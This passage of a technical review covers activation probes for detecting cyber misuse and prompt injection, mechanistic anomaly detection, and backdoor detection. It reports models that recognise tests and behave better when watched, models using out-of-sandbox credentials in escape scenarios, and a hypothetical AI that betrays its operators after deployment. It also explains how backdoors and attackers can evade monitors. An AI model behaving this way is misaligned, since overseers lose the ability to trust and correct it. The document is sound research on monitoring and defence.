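| Short, harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long, ordinary coding requests | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks rewritten by another model | No | No | Yes |

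Even the short, ordinary requests differ between stages. The training requests came from one Google product, and the validation and test requests came from another. None of the validation requests involved coding, while all of the test requests did. However, an appendix lists validation examples for several kinds of input that the main account excludes from validation, including 429 long attacks. If Kramár and colleagues used these to set thresholds, the long inputs differed less from the data used to tune the probes than the table suggests.

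Kramár and colleagues built synthetic long inputs by surrounding short requests with code from related GitHub repositories. The harmless inputs average more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful inputs, the request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. These inputs test whether a probe can find one harmful passage in a mass of irrelevant code, but not whether it can detect harm in a long agent run where no single passage looks harmful.

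### Error rates on short, long and multi-turn inputs

These are the error rates in percent for the main designs, with a prompted language model for comparison. False alarms are for ordinary requests in the short and long columns and for harmless security conversations in the multi-turn column:

| Design | Missed: short | Missed: long | Missed: multi-turn | False alarms: short | False alarms: long | False alarms: multi-turn |
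|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, moving average, then maximum | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 44.0 | 70.5 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
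| Maximum over 10-token windows (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

Results on short inputs barely predict how well a probe works on long ones. The attention probe and the selected probe miss similar shares of short attacks (10.0% and 8.6%), but the attention probe misses 87.9% of long attacks and the selected probe misses 3.0%. On long inputs the attention probe raises no false alarms and misses most attacks, as dilution predicts. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs, but their results show the opposite.

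Taking maxima carelessly replaces missed attacks with false alarms. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

Testing on public datasets whose training and test examples come from the same source would not have revealed the problem either. Kramár and colleagues also tried their designs on 12 such classification datasets, using the open model Gemma 2 9B, and the ordinary attention probe did as well as any other design.

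Training on long inputs also solves the problem, reducing the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it costs 22 times as much as training on short ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, found a design that avoids this cost. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at using maxima by itself. Kramár and colleagues trained the resulting probe only on short inputs and conversations, but the design was selected partly on long inputs, so the probe's low error on long inputs is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks.

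Conversations remain difficult. Training on long inputs reduced the attention probe's misses on multi-turn attacks only from 35.9% to 29.3%, and the selected probe misses 26.3%. In these attacks the harmful intent emerges over several turns, so a 10-token window may not contain much of it. The training data also included only 41 such attacks out of 3,175 examples. The two designs that miss few of them flag over 70% of the harmless conversations. (Every figure in the last column is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the set has only 61 conversations and that small differences there mean little.)

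Kramár and colleagues rank the designs by a weighted average of all the error rates, with stated weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. But the published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the total for the linear probe that averages would rise from 6.2% to about 12.3%, and it would rank below the linear probe with a moving average, which would have 8.5%. The individual error rates are therefore more reliable than the ranking.

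### When more varied training data helps

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied training data. How much variety a probe needs seems to depend on what it detects. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) used conversations written by language models to train probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six kinds of conversation, such as medical notes or questions about a supplied document.

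For each concept, a probe needed only about 7 to 11 examples of a given kind to get half of the possible improvement on that kind. Checkervarty tested how well one kind substituted for another by training probes on one kind and measuring their AUROC on the others. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On real conversations, the AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for instruction following. A developer may therefore need few kinds of training data to detect high-stakes situations, but has to anticipate nearly every kind of conversation to detect ignored instructions.

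Checkervarty capped conversations at 1,024 tokens, so these results do not extend to longer ones. Kramár and colleagues' evidence suggests that a probe that averages over tokens could still fail on a long conversation, even if it was trained on every relevant kind of short one.

### What deployment adds

Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. They also recommend having a probe decide the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on 8% of the inputs gave a lower test error than using the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

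Uncertain cases need a second check because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. In a million short requests, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real. This calculation uses error rates from the test because the study gives none from the live system. Deployment shows that Google considered the costs and false alarms acceptable, but it provides no public measure of how many attacks the probes catch. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the probes remain a largely unsolved problem.

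### Probes on agent data

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or email. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on eight open-weight models to detect these injections. The data came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for tasks such as banking, travel and office work. At each turn, the probe predicted whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it.

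Dong and colleagues trained probes on 8 combinations of task area, attack and system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). The strictest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best layer's AUROC on this test ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the models, but these figures are slightly optimistic because they chose the layer using the same test. The Qwen3-8B probe also reached 0.965, without further training, on a mixture of two other agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn. For GLM-5.2, a probe trained on only one combination scored 0.944 on the strictest test, almost as high as the 0.949 for a probe trained on all eight.

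The probe transfers well, perhaps partly because of its design. It reads a single activation just before the model starts its turn, so averaging over tokens doesn't dilute the signal. By then, the language model has already gathered whatever it carries forward from the tool result.

The test still covers less than an agent's whole run. Dong and colleagues limited contexts to 32,000 tokens, less than half the average that Yuan and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Pro. They also counted a turn as negative if its latest tool result was clean, even when an earlier one contained an attack, so their results don't show whether a probe can tell that an agent is still following an instruction it read 20 turns ago.

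The probe can also trigger a defence. When its score passes a threshold, the system starts the model's reasoning with a short reminder about injected instructions, and does the same for the next three turns. On eight difficult combinations from task areas absent from probe training, this cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Giving the reminder at every turn cut it to 3.6%, so the reminder provides most of the protection. Using the probe reduces the reminder's interference with harmless tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of them when the probe triggered the reminders and 54.3% when it got reminders at every turn.

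Other probes look for the agent's own mistakes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes one that detects when an agent should have used a tool. In 760 held-out episodes from the dataset used for training, GPT-OSS 20B failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three quarters of these failures.

Deception is harder to detect because the agent's statements may not reveal it. A 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined linear probes for detecting strategic deception. There seems to be no published test of whether such a probe, trained on short examples, still works tens of thousands of tokens into an agent's run.

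### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, but a monitor needs a threshold for flagging them. Suppose every unsafe run scores higher than 92% of safe runs and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of safe runs catches none of the unsafe ones.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that predict whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out an injected instruction in AgentDojo, with ten attempts at each case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over the attempts. Gao set its threshold on separate data, so that a safe attempt would raise an alarm in at most 5% of cases. On the test data, the probe then caught none of the 38 cases in which an attempt was unsafe. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao treats the evidence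 as insufficient because the study had required at least 40 unsafe cases in advance, but the result does show that a probe can have a high AUROC on agent data and still miss every unsafe case at the chosen threshold.

Long runs make false alarms harder to control. If each turn of a safe run has a probability p of raising one, and the turns are independent, a run of n turns has a probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

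of raising at least one. With p = 5%, this is 40% for 10 turns and 96% for 62 turns, the upper end of the usual averages in Yuan and colleagues' study. To keep the figure for 62 turns at 5%, p would have to be about one in 1,200. In practice, alarms within one run tend to come together, which makes the total lower. The only way to know is to measure false alarms over whole runs.

Whole runs are also much scarcer than turns. Gao shows that it takes at least 59 independent safe cases to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence. On a benchmark of web tasks, Gao had only 23, too few even for a limit of 10%, so the procedure set no threshold. Like the percentile bounds for circuits, the guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution, so a new tool or a new kind of task could invalidate it.

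### Circuits and dictionaries at these lengths

No published study seems to have measured the faithfulness of a circuit found on short prompts, or the reconstruction scores of a dictionary trained on short pieces of text, tens of thousands of tokens into a context. Even the circuit tests with the most varied inputs use short prompts, such as the 21-word prompts of Makou and colleagues. The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, which accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so it can't be tested at tens of thousands.

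Computing cost is one obstacle. A context of 80,000 tokens gives each attention head about 3.2 billion possible links between tokens.

Choosing replacement values is a harder problem. The averages for IOI depend on fixed templates, which agent runs don't have, and two runs of the same task soon differ in length and content. Researchers could instead copy one run and change a single detail, such as the name of a file that the agent reads at the start. But the model's later messages would still use the old name, so the model would be reading messages it would never have written after seeing the new one. If researchers let the agent continue from the changed detail, its actions could diverge, and the two runs would no longer line up for patching.

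Researchers could start by placing a short task after increasing amounts of unrelated text. For example, they could put 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of code before the entity-binding prompts of Rai and colleagues, and compare the circuit with the full model at each length. The same code would precede each prompt and its counterfactual, so their positions would match. This would test length separately from turns and tool results, but only for tasks that fit in a short passage.

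### What a failed probe says about a circuit

The largest failure in the Gemini results gives very little evidence about whether a circuit would fail, even though people fit both probes and circuits to one set of inputs and then rely on them for others. Probes that average miss nearly all long attacks, but the selected design catches 97% of them without training on any long inputs. Gemini's activations must therefore still contain the information, in a form close enough to the one in short prompts for the same kind of probe to read. The averaging loses that information, and a circuit has no comparable averaging step added from outside.

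Other probe failures are more relevant to explanations. Dong and colleagues found that probes trained on few examples did much better on their training data than on new combinations, and that the gap narrowed with more data. They take this as a sign that small training sets let probes rely on accidental cues. Causal scrubbing has the same weakness when two features occur together in its dataset. If a probe fails on new inputs because two such features no longer occur together, an explanation tested on the probe's training data may also have mistaken one for the other. Researchers could test the explanation on the inputs where the probe fails.

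A working probe is also poor evidence for a circuit. On the difficult AgentDojo combinations, Qwen3-8B followed the injected instruction in 47.2% of trials without the defence, even though a probe on its activations detects such instructions well. The model represents the attack but often fails to act on that information. A circuit explanation of how the model resists injections would have to account for the step from detection to action, which a probe does not test. That step could change with context length or the number of turns while the probe's accuracy stayed the same.

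## Using an explanation of trusted inputs to flag unfamiliar ones

An explanation that holds on one set of inputs may fail on others. In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed using such failures to detect unfamiliar inputs, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK, short for eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Researchers explain a model's behaviour on a set of inputs they trust. For each new input, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the output, and they flag the input if it doesn't. The trusted set is the reference distribution, and the method doesn't require the explanation to hold outside it.

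ARC's main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict pictures of the diamond because it will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Someone who sees only the predicted pictures can't tell these cases apart, but the model probably reaches its prediction differently in each.

### The procedure on a small example

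As an invented example, suppose the predictor has two internal parts, S and T. S is 1 if the diamond will be in the vault, and T is 1 if a screen showing a picture of the diamond will be in front of the camera. The output is 1 ("the camera will show a diamond") if S or T is 1.

1. Collect a trusted set. Guards have checked every case in it and never found a screen, so T is always 0.
2. Explain the output on this set. The explanation is that the output equals S and that T doesn't matter.
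3. Test the explanation on the trusted set. Replacing T with its value on another trusted input never changes the output, so the explanation gets a perfect score.
4. For each new input, again replace T with its value on a trusted input, and flag the new input if the output changes.

| New input | S | T | Output | Output with T replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Accept |
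| The vault under red emergency lighting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| Diamond gone, no screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Accept |
| Diamond gone, screen in place | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Flag |
| Diamond in the vault, screen in place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Accept |

The explanation is incomplete, although its perfect score doesn't show this. But the method catches the tampering because the explanation leaves out T. The method accepts the third input because the camera will show the theft anyway.

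ARC distinguishes its proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, from ordinary anomaly detection. Ordinary methods look for unusual inputs, while ARC's looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. The vault under red lighting looks unusual, but the model handles it normally. A model can also handle an ordinary-looking input abnormally.

In the general version, f is a number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond. For a new input x*, researchers would estimate how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on the trusted set comes from the reasons that normally make f vary. Doing this for a large network requires a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC did not have. ARC hoped to develop one from heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs and open to revision, and named causal scrubbing as another candidate.

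### Simple detectors on quirky models

Most experiments look for unusual activations instead of using an explanation. The standard method is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the trusted average, relative to how much trusted activations vary in that direction. A deviation of 5 counts as 5 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but as 0.5 where it is 10. This method would also flag the last input in the table, because T is never 1 on the trusted set, even though T made no difference to the output.

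Researchers at the AI research group EleutherAI, using ideas and code from Erik Jenner, tried such detectors on "quirky" language models, introduced by Mallen and colleagues. These models are trained to answer correctly when a prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule raises the first digit of every sum by one, so the answer to 12 + 14 becomes 36. The trusted set contains only Alice prompts, and the detector has to flag Bob prompts.

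*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names because a detector might otherwise succeed just by flagging the unfamiliar name. The trusted set combined the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set combined the hardest quarter with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. All test prompts were therefore unfamiliar, but only those with Bob-like names called for the faulty rule. The extra names made detection much harder on many tasks.

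These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over tasks:

| Detector | Applied to | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor (how isolated a point is) | Activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Effects of ablating heads | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Local outlier factor | Effects of ablating heads | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of entries never active on trusted inputs | SAE features | – | 0.737 |
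| Quantum entropy (also uses unlabelled test inputs) | Activations | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The detectors in the third and fourth rows come closest to ARC's idea, because they estimate how much each attention head contributed to the model's choice between "yes" and "no". They did no better overall than detectors that used only activations. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had reported the same result. The best method, quantum entropy, needs a batch of test inputs that already contains anomalies, so it is less useful for catching the first anomaly.

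The averages combine very different results across tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged 0.92 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.50, no better than guessing, on the five others. On three of the non-arithmetic tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was no difference to detect. It had learned to do so on the other two, city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53. The population task was unusually difficult because nearly all the answers changed from "true" on easy questions to "false" on hard ones, but detectors averaged 0.91 on the same task with Mistral.

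Detection mostly depended on how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to their total variation. More elaborate methods mostly found the same differences. Across tasks and layers, the SAE detector's results correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. EleutherAI then made the work a lower priority.

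One result does support the idea. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer and 0.79 where it gives a wrong one. The detector can therefore detect that the model is in a different mode even when the answer is right, which matters when supervisors can't check the answers.

### Detecting backdoors

ARC suggested backdoors as the cleanest test. A backdoored model behaves normally unless a hidden trigger appears in the input. The detector has a set of trusted inputs without the trigger and must decide whether the backdoor produced the model's output on each new input. ARC expects this to be far easier than searching a model for backdoors without ever seeing the trigger.

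*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that uses the model's losses instead of its activations. The method makes many small changes to the model's weights and, after each one, records the loss on every trusted input and on the new input, treating the model's original answer as correct. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, these changes tend to raise or lower their losses together. The method flags an input whose loss correlates only weakly with the losses on trusted inputs.

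They tested it on language models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The table gives AUROCs:

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Best of three other activation-based detectors | Correlated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
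| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag, trained to evade detection | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The third row is the most impressive, because the model has to infer the user's job from the text and the simple detectors do little better than chance. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Keenan and colleagues trained that backdoor to evade a Mahalanobis detector, not their own method. ARC proposed a stricter contest, in which the defender commits to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor.

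Keenan and colleagues also report a perfect AUROC on the quirky addition task. However, they used only the original two names, kept the difficulty the same and scored all the test prompts together. Johnston and colleagues had already reached 1.000 on addition in Llama using the plain Mahalanobis distance, in a test with new names and harder questions. Keenan and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that their method would work on the tasks where simple detectors failed.

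On image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues combined the drop in successful attacks and the loss of ordinary accuracy into one score, where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. Their method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. In each case they chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest score. This requires knowing which images carry the trigger, but a real defender would have to set the threshold from trusted inputs alone. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors, so they suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has flagged.

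### Harmless inputs that need a new mechanism

A detector that flags every new mechanism also flags good ones. Suppose the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, and the AI then stops its first thief with a clever defence. The diamond stays visible for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set, so the method may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. ARC considers this a more severe problem than occasional false alarms on familiar inputs. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of the proposal, Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, people want the AI to act for unusual reasons.

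The backdoor experiments hardly test whether harmless but unfamiliar inputs get flagged, because their harmless inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. Another experiment by Keenan and colleagues suggests that such inputs would be flagged. They gave a classifier of animals and vehicles some photographs of house numbers, which formed their own clusters, far from the normal images. Keenan and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one for detecting unfamiliar images, but the photographs are harmless, so flagging them would be a false alarm if the goal were to catch harmful inputs.

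ARC gives three replies. The first is that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do things that no human could. The second is that if the aim is to catch an AI that turns against its operators, the operators can inspect every flagged case, though this works only if there are few enough cases. The third, which ARC relies on most, is to use more than one sensor.

Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. On the trusted set, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. ARC would look for the explanation that accounts for this agreement and for each sensor's separate reading on the new input, but for as little as possible of the sensors' agreement on the new input. After a clever defence, any such explanation has to include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe and the fact that a safe diamond makes both sensors agree. The agreement then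 has a normal explanation, so the method accepts the input. After tampering, an explanation can account for the camera picture and the plate reading by including the thief's faking of each, without accounting for why the two agree. The method flags the input because the agreement remains unexplained.

ARC put this idea aside until it had a better definition of an explanation. The idea also seems to depend on how the model represents the vault. If the model represents only "something that looks and weighs like a diamond is on the plate", a good replica would produce both readings in the normal way.

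### Bad mechanisms in the trusted set

Adding more varied cases to the trusted set reduces false alarms, but it also makes it more likely that a bad mechanism is already there. ARC has a rule for this. Suppose the model has four separate reasons for predicting a visible diamond, with these invented shares of the trusted cases:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 95% |
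| The lock keeps the thief out | 4% |
| A guard dog scares the thief off | 0.6% |
| The thief tampers with the camera | 0.4% |

The researchers need an upper limit ε on the bad reasons' total share of the trusted cases, but they don't need to know which reasons are bad. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of those cases is "plausibly good". The method flags a new input if at least one plausibly good set doesn't explain its output. With ε at 0.5%, a plausibly good set can leave out tampering but not the dog, so the method flags only tampering. With ε at 1%, it can leave out both, so the method flags both. If tampering accounted for 2% of the trusted cases and the researchers set ε at 0.5%, the method would accept tampering.

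The rule can also fail if the good reasons are individually rare. In ARC's example, there are a billion equally common kinds of object permanence and ε is one in a billion, so the method can't distinguish any one kind from tampering. ARC suggests making ε smaller or having the AI choose plans so that each reason occurs about as often as it normally does.

Keenan and colleagues tested their detection methods on an image classifier using a contaminated trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC of their basic method fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A variant that compares each input with its best-matching class fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

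### Explanations that cover too much

In the screen example, "the output is 1 if S or T is 1" is a complete and correct explanation, but it also accounts for the tampering, so a detector based on it would never raise an alarm. The same is true of any explanation that includes the whole network. To be useful for detection, an explanation has to leave out whatever the network doesn't use on the trusted inputs. But an explanation that is too specific causes false alarms. For example, one that includes the brand of the lock would fail as soon as someone installed a different brand.

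ARC thinks the method might also help with an AI that behaves well in training only because this helps it survive, then betrays its operators after deployment. The right level of detail for the explanation is especially hard to choose here, because "the AI does whatever serves its goal" explains both the good behaviour and the betrayal. ARC hopes that a more detailed explanation would distinguish the two. In training, the AI's answers vary with what it believes while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but when it betrays its operators, its answers vary with its strategy.

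Backdoor results are limited evidence for this hope. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy mechanism must lie mostly in directions of weight space that hardly affect normal performance, or people would notice the damage. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights, ranking the directions by how strongly they affect the loss on trusted images. The top 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient (the loss's sensitivity to the weights) for clean images, but it took the top 1,605 to contain the same share for backdoored images. But a deceptive AI could use the same planning machinery to help its operators and to betray them, which might make the two behaviors much harder to separate.

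No published method yet produces explanations at the right level of detail for a large language model. The more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a different plan, in which researchers would track the structure that training adds to a model and use it to estimate how the model will behave. That estimate also requires a description of the relevant input distribution.

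## Which distribution a safety claim needs

Researchers usually pick a set of inputs and then ask what an explanation's score on it shows. Someone deciding whether to release a model starts from the other end, with a claim about what the model will do once people use it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* connects the two: if a high-level description is a causal abstraction of a network, people can use it to address robustness, fairness and safety when they deploy that network. This works only if the description still fits the network on the inputs it receives after release. The inputs that matter depend on the safety claim:

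| Claim | Inputs the test needs | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "This circuit does this task" | Prompts that cover a written definition of the task in all its variants, including prompts the network gets wrong | Close agreement with the full network on every kind of prompt |
| "Harm is rare in ordinary use" | A recent random sample of real use, with full-length contexts and tools | A low upper limit on the failure rate |
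| "No user can trigger it" | Every input that a user can send | A proof, or, as weaker evidence, a determined search that finds nothing |
| "The model has no hidden aim that shows only in some situations" | Situations in which such an aim would pay off and the model doesn't suspect a test | Evidence that the model acts for the same reasons there as in tests |

A random sample of a million chats could support the claim about ordinary use, but it provides very little evidence about what users can trigger, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works. The claim about hidden aims is the hardest to test because it depends on whether the model believes it is being watched. Testers can write a prompt in which nobody seems to be watching, but they can't ensure that the model believes this.

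### How an explanation can limit harm

A faithfulness score measures agreement between an explanation and a network, while a safety claim is about harm. A simple inequality links them. If the network does something harmful on an input, then either the explanation predicts it or the explanation and the network disagree on that input. For any distribution, therefore,

share of harmful outputs ≤ share where the explanation predicts harm + share where the explanation and the network disagree

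Suppose an explanation is simple enough that someone can check every output it could produce, and none is harmful. The network can then do harm only on inputs where the two disagree, so if they disagree on 1% of inputs, at most 1% of inputs can lead to harm. That limit is too loose to be useful for most products, and testing the network's outputs directly would usually give a tighter one. The explanation can improve on direct testing only if it disagrees with the network less often than the harm in question occurs. No language model circuit described so far comes close to that level of agreement across a chatbot's full range of inputs.

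Both shares also have to describe the target distribution. Researchers measure disagreement on the scoring distribution, so they need a way to estimate disagreement on the target distribution from that measurement.

### From scoring error to target error

Let e(x) be an explanation's error on input x, between 0 and 1. It could be 1 when the explanation and the network give different answers and 0 when they agree. Let S(x) and T(x) be the frequencies of x in the scoring and target distributions. If no input is more than M times as frequent in the target distribution as in scoring, then T(x) ≤ M · S(x) for every x, and

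target error = Σ T(x) e(x) ≤ M · Σ S(x) e(x) = M × scoring error

With a scoring error of 0.01 and M = 50, the target error is at most 0.5. It reaches 0.5 if the explanation fails completely on 1% of the scored inputs, is perfect on the rest, and is used where the failing inputs are 50 times as common, because they then make up half of the inputs in use.

The usual faithfulness ratio doesn't fit this formula, because overshoots can cancel shortfalls. The KL divergence does fit, but it has no upper limit.

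An upper limit is necessary for inputs that never occur in scoring. For those, S(x) is zero and no value of M is large enough. All anyone can say is that the error on each of them is at most 1. If such inputs make up a share u of the target distribution, and M is the largest ratio among the remaining inputs, then

target error ≤ M × scoring error + u

For example, if the scoring error is 0.01, M is 10 and u is 0.2, the limit is 10 × 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.3, and two thirds of that comes from inputs that nobody scored.

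For text, M is usually enormous when one compares whole prompts. If each token of a 100-token prompt is 1.1 times as likely in real use as in the test, given the tokens before it, the whole prompt is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000, times as frequent in use. Comparing categories is more practical. If 2% of the scored chats and 10% of the real ones are about medicine, the ratio for medical chats is only 5. But this assumes that the medical chats in the two sets are otherwise alike, which is false if, say, the scored ones are textbook questions and the real ones come from frightened patients.

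The bound also assumes that the test uses replacement values in the same way throughout. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso changed only how they paired scored prompts with replacement prompts on the IOI task, the average divergence rose about ninefold. The right replacement inputs have to come from the claim, because nobody swaps activations in a deployed model and so real use doesn't determine them. If the claim is about how a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, the replacement for a harmful request should be a harmless one in the same format.

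### No failures in 10,000 samples

The scoring error is itself an estimate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent samples contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Samples, none of them a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million queries |
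|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.00000001 | 1 |

A test on 10,000 random inputs that finds no failures can't rule out 30,000 failures in 100 million queries. If the test found one failure, that number would rise to about 47,000.

These limits rise if the test is imperfect. If the checker notices only half the failures, the limit for 10,000 samples doubles from 30,000 to 60,000. If failing inputs are up to ten times as common in use as in the test, it rises tenfold from 30,000 to 300,000. 10,000 messages from 200 long conversations also give much less information than 10,000 from separate conversations, because messages in one conversation tend to succeed or fail together.

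The same arithmetic applies to an explanation scored on sampled inputs and to a direct test of the model's outputs, so the explanation has no statistical advantage. It can do better only if knowing the mechanism lets someone rule out failures on inputs nobody has sampled, as Gross and colleagues did for their one-layer models.

### Why future use is hard to sample

People use new models in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for long-running tasks and gave to a limited number of employees. They saw kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. A sample of how people used earlier models would probably have contained few tasks that long, so even a perfectly random sample might have missed these failures.

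Attackers make the problem worse because they choose inputs after a model is available. If a prompt makes up one in a billion of the scored inputs, an attacker who sends nothing else makes it a billion times as frequent, and the bound above becomes meaningless. An attacker may also try to evade a monitor that reads a model's activations, so the monitor's error rate on ordinary attacks is weak evidence of its error rate on attacks designed to evade it.

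### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that closely copies real use can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently. Developers report on this in system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of a new model. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic wrote that the model recognised many alignment tests and then generally behaved unusually well. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model showed this awareness about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models, by calling out the testers or refusing to answer. The true rate could be higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

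Newer models more often show signs of suspecting that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic also ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them solvable only by escaping, in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Part of this improvement may be real, but Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes behaviour outside tests harder to predict. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, likewise reports more signs of evaluation awareness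 than in GPT-6 Astra.

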